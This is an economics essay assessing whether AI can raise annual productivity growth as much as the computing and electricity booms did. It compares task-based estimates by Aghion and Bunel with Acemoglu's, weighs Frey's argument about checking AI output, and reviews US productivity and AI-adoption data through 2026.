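Even rapid adoption might not bring France the full American gain. Of the 0.67 points that ICT added in the United States between 1995 and 2005, 0.25 came from producing the technology. A country that used computers as well but imported all of them would have gained only 0.42. Reducing the 0.8 points by the same proportion gives 0.5. France has AI companies of its own and could keep some of the gain from production, but the commission's lower estimate of €250 billion a year by 2034 depends on the full 0.8.

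## Whether AI fits the historical range

Aghion and Bunel's second method uses evidence about AI itself. Its central result is 0.68 points a year, close to the 0.8 from the computing boom. But they took the formula from Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who got only 0.07 points with it.

### Adding up gains task by task

The task-based method estimates how much AI will lower the cost of things the economy already produces. If a task accounts for 1% of GDP and AI makes it a fifth cheaper, the economy can produce the same output with 0.2% fewer resources, a TFP gain of about 0.2%. Aghion and Bunel calculate the total as

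TFP gain over ten years = share of GDP from tasks exposed to AI × share of those tasks where using AI pays × labour cost saved × labour's share of the value produced

Aghion and Bunel's central scenario is 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 = 0.068, a gain of 6.8% over ten years, or 0.68 percentage points a year. The table compares it with Acemoglu's calculation and with the two ends of their own range.

| | Acemoglu | Lowest | Central | Highest |
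|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed tasks, share of GDP | 0.199 | 0.185 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Share where AI pays | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Labour cost saved | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Labour's share | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| TFP gain per year | 0.07 points | 0.07 points | 0.68 points | 1.24 points |

The first row matters most. Acemoglu's 0.199 comes from a study of which tasks AI could speed up considerably, while the 0.60 comes from a study of the abilities each job requires. Using 0.199 in the central scenario cuts the result from 0.68 to 0.23 points.

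For the second row, both calculations start from a finding that American firms would save money by automating only 23% of the suitable computer-vision tasks at current costs. Acemoglu keeps that figure, but Aghion and Bunel raise it to 50% because they expect computing costs to fall 22% a year. For the third row, Aghion and Bunel average the results of experiments with programmers, writers and customer-service staff, while Acemoglu leaves out the programmers because their task was too narrow.

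Aghion and Bunel call 0.68 points their median estimate, but it uses values at or near the top of the range for two of its three uncertain inputs. With all three inputs in the middle of their ranges, the result is 0.43. But AI costs have probably fallen faster than Aghion and Bunel assumed. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that better algorithms make models three times more efficient each year. If AI paid for itself in 80% of exposed tasks, the 0.68 estimate would rise to 1.09. Acemoglu's assumption that this share stays at 23% for a decade now looks much too cautious.

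The central estimate cannot be compared directly with the historical range, because 0.68 is a gain in TFP, while 0.8 and 1.3 are gains in labour productivity. When TFP rises, firms usually invest more, which raises output per hour further. If capital grows as fast as output and has a weight of 0.3, the gain in labour productivity is the TFP gain divided by 0.7. The central estimate then becomes 0.97 points, which is inside the historical range, and the full range of estimates becomes roughly 0.1 to 1.8.

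The two methods therefore agree better after the conversion than before it. This is still weak support for the historical comparison, because the task-based range is wide enough to fit almost any earlier boom. Aghion and Bunel also published their choice of inputs when the historical figures were already public. Other economists have chosen different inputs. *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar calculation for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, which gives about 0.18 points.

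### Why AI might do less than computers did

The economist Carl Benedikt Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution*, thinks the world would be lucky to get even another short computing boom. Computers made it faster to calculate and find information, and people could usually rely on the results. AI produces new text and code that can look right but be wrong, so an expert still has to check it. The gain is the time AI saves on the draft minus the time spent checking it.

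Frey contrasts two studies. In customer support, where answers are fairly standard and easy to judge, an AI assistant raised productivity by about 14%. But experienced programmers working on their own projects took about 19% longer when they could use AI, largely because they spent time writing prompts, waiting for results and correcting them. Frey also worries that firms will hire fewer junior lawyers and analysts, and later lack the experts they need to check AI's work.

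The programming result is weak evidence about the next decade because the tools dated from early 2025. Carollo and colleagues cite later work by METR, which ran the trial, on how newer models complete increasingly long programming tasks. However, longer tasks can leave more to check, and a mistake by an AI system that moves money or changes a database can do more damage than one in a draft.

The 0.40 in the task-based formula already allows for some checking, since the experiments measured what people achieved with AI's help. Frey's argument is a stronger objection to applying the same saving to the other exposed tasks, where errors may be harder to spot. If extra checking used up half the saving everywhere, the central figure would fall to 0.34 points of TFP growth, or about 0.5 points of labour productivity growth. AI would then add less to growth than computing did, as Frey expects.

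### Why AI might do more

Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, answer "probably not", but they still expect much faster growth than Aghion and Bunel do. They consider total GDP growth of 4–5% a year a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years, compared with about 2% now. They stress that this is not a forecast and that the uncertainty is enormous.

The extra growth would be two to three points a year, about twice the historical range of 0.8 to 1.3 points. An economy growing by 2% a year is 22% larger after ten years. It would be 32% larger with an extra 0.8 points of growth a year, 38% larger with 1.3 points, and 55% larger with 2.5 points.

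AI could have such a large effect if it replaces workers across much of the economy. Factories with electric motors and offices with computers still needed people, so adding machines without adding staff brought smaller and smaller gains. With a capital weight of 0.3, doubling capital raises output by 23%. If AI did most of the work and raised that weight to 0.9, doubling capital would raise output by 87%, and the economy could grow very fast by reinvesting its output.

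Moll and Imas accept that a standard growth model can produce an explosion in this way, but they doubt that the real economy will meet all the conditions. Automation would have to spread quickly through every industry, and firms would need buyers for the extra output. People would also have to keep spending heavily on the things AI makes. If those things become cheap, people may spend more of their income on personal services or on goods that need scarce materials. Slow progress in producing those services and goods would then hold back total growth.

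Frey's argument concerns the same obstacle. If a person has to approve every legal filing or change to a program, output still depends on the number of qualified people, and extra computing power soon brings little benefit. Moll and Imas could reply that long before AI removes that limit everywhere, it can raise growth more than the computing boom did. Growth of 4–5% requires much less automation than the growth of 10–15% that Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, has suggested.

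AI also starts from a larger base than earlier technologies. Bontadini and colleagues point out that producing and delivering software already makes up about 4% of GDP in some economies. Steam engine production reached that share only in the 1860s, about a century after the technology appeared. Computers were still a tiny share of the American economy's inputs in the early 1990s. Because AI improves software that firms already use, it could affect total productivity sooner.

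Bontadini and colleagues use the growth of investment in software, research and similar assets to estimate that AI could add as much as 1 point a year to labour productivity growth in the United States, but only about 0.3 points in Europe. The American figure is within Aghion and Bunel's range, but the European one is less than half the lower end, which casts further doubt on the commission's use of 0.8 for France.

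### AI's help in producing ideas

Any gains from using AI in research could last longer than other gains from AI, but neither of Aghion and Bunel's methods counts them. Baily and colleagues contrast the light bulb, which brought a one-off gain, with the compound microscope, which made research more productive and so could raise growth for as long as scientists kept making discoveries faster. The electric dynamo falls between the two because later improvements and inventions prolonged its effect.

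Suppose TFP grows by 1% a year, all of it from research. If AI helps researchers produce 40% more useful ideas each year, TFP growth rises to 1.4%. It stays at that rate after every laboratory has adopted AI, because the laboratories keep producing 40% more ideas than they would without AI.

At a conference in Shanghai in September 2026, Aghion called 0.68 percentage points a lower bound on AI's boost to annual productivity growth and said that AI's help with ideas could add at least 0.4 more, for a total of about 1.08. That might exceed the effect of the IT revolution, according to 陈 (2026) in *诺奖得主阿吉翁：AI有望使生产率增速每年提高1.08个百分点*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The total falls within the historical range, but it does not confirm the historical comparison because it builds on the task-based method. If the 0.68 and the 0.4 both refer to TFP, the equivalent gain in labour productivity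 is about 1.5 points, more than either historical figure.

There is good evidence that AI can help researchers. Carollo and colleagues mention AI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, as well as protein research and programming for AI research itself. It is less clear how much such discoveries will raise output per hour, or when. Aghion and Bunel note that AI can propose millions of new materials, but scientists still have to test them in the lab, so the problem of checking that Frey describes applies to research too. Ideas may also become harder to find as researchers use up the easier ones, and the growth rate would then eventually fall back.

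Computing gives another reason for caution. In Bontadini and colleagues' classification, ICT was also an invention that improved research, while electricity was not. Yet the American computing boom ended after about a decade. Baily and colleagues point out that AI may be no more important than earlier IT advances whose effects are already part of normal growth. To raise growth above its usual rate, AI has to speed up research by more than earlier tools did.

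### American productivity since 2024

Aghion and Bunel expected the extra growth to start in 2024. American output per hour outside farming rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Whether that is a boom depends on the baseline it is compared with, as it did for electricity and computing.

The table uses three possible baselines. The first comes from Bontadini and colleagues. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist and former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, gave the other two in comments to Yicai in July 2026.

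| Baseline | Growth per year | Latest year minus baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Average for 2012–2017 | 0.8% | 1.3 points |
| Rate from which Furman expects growth to rise | 1.5% | 0.6 points |
| Average since the end of 2019 | 2.1% | 0 points |

The first row matches the electricity figure exactly, but growth had already picked up before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. It averaged 2.0% from 2017 to 2024. The last row suggests no recent acceleration, although its baseline includes the years when AI should have had an effect.

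Bontadini and colleagues think AI contributed to the earlier acceleration. They calculate that making and using software, including the related research, accounted for 0.6 points of the 1.2-point rise between 2012–2017 and 2017–2024. They start the later period in 2017 because the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was introduced that year. But the 0.6 points include all software, from payroll programs to chatbots, and few businesses could use generative AI for most of that period, so AI's own share was probably much smaller. Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve conclude that AI's effect on total productivity has been small so far and that the recent improvement probably has older causes.

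Industry data support the same conclusion. In *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, Cakir Melek and Miller (2026) find that a few industries produced most of the productivity gains since late 2022. Industries that used more AI tended to grow faster, but AI adoption explained little of the overall change.

Furman told Yicai that AI might have added about half a percentage point of productivity growth in total since 2019. Growth in Aghion and Bunel's range, an extra 0.8 to 1.3 points a year, would have raised output per hour by about 2.2% to 3.6% between the start of 2024 and September 2026. Furman's estimate is less than a quarter of the lower figure. However, he expects productivity growth to rise from 1.5% to about 2.5%, and a gain of about one point is well within the range.

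In November 2026, Furman (2026) still described the signs of higher productivity as "debatable and not large" in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*. AI had raised GDP mainly through spending. Using the Federal Reserve's economic model, Furman estimates that data-centre construction had raised American GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the effect of the accompanying rise in share prices. This extra demand can raise GDP without AI making anyone more productive, so it does not count towards the forecast.

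Some economists are more optimistic, including Imas, who concluded in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* in March 2026 that a large upward revision to the official figures showed the first gains from AI. But Frey prefers a Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco series that removes the effect of firms working their staff and machines harder in good times. In that series, labour productivity grew by just 0.2% over the year to the end of 2025. Ilian Mihov, an economist at INSEAD, told Yicai that TFP did not drive the gains of 2024 and 2025, and that its growth had turned negative in 2026.

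Three years of data cannot distinguish Acemoglu's estimate of 0.07 points from Aghion and Bunel's 0.8. Newsroom America reported annualised productivity growth of 1.4% in the second quarter of 2026 and, in *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026), 3.6% in the third. Annual figures vary less but are still noisy. If growth in a typical year is 1.5 points above or below its trend, and each year's deviation is independent of the last, a three-year average will typically be about 0.9 points off, which is more than the whole computing effect. The data would have revealed a jump of several points, but there has been none.

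There is less evidence for Europe, where the electricity figure comes from. When Bontadini and colleagues finished their study in late 2025, they had too little post-pandemic data to judge Europe's recent performance.

### How fast firms are adopting AI

AI has spread quickly by historical standards. According to Wells (2026) in *Will AI Investments Pay Off?*, 55% of people in the United States said in August 2025 that they used it. Wells also cites a 2024 adoption rate of 78% for businesses, which is higher than the rate for personal computers or the internet at a comparable stage.

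Estimates of AI adoption by businesses vary widely. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy*, reports that about 18% of American firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025, based on Census Bureau data. The American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence* gives a share of 69%, from a survey of executives in four countries around the same time. Differences in the size of the firms surveyed could explain much of the gap, since most firms are small and large ones are more likely to use AI somewhere.

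Neither figure measures how much work firms do with AI. A company counts as an adopter even if only a few employees use a chatbot, just as a factory in 1900 could own one electric motor and still run most of its machines on steam. But Aghion and Bunel's central scenario requires firms to use AI for tasks worth 30% of GDP (0.60 × 0.50) by the end of the decade. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, describe current adoption at American firms as widespread but shallow.

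The surveyed executives reported higher productivity, but the measured gains were smaller than they perceived. The gains also seemed to come more from innovation and higher demand than from lower costs. If that pattern continues, the task-based formula will miss part of AI's effect because it includes only savings on existing tasks.

Furman divides firms into three groups. Some have become less productive for now because they employ people to work out how to use AI but have gained little from it. Most make little or no use of it. Perhaps 10% have found uses that bring large gains. Furman expects the other firms to catch up. He thinks productivity could rise even if AI models stopped improving, because firms use only a small part of what existing models can do.
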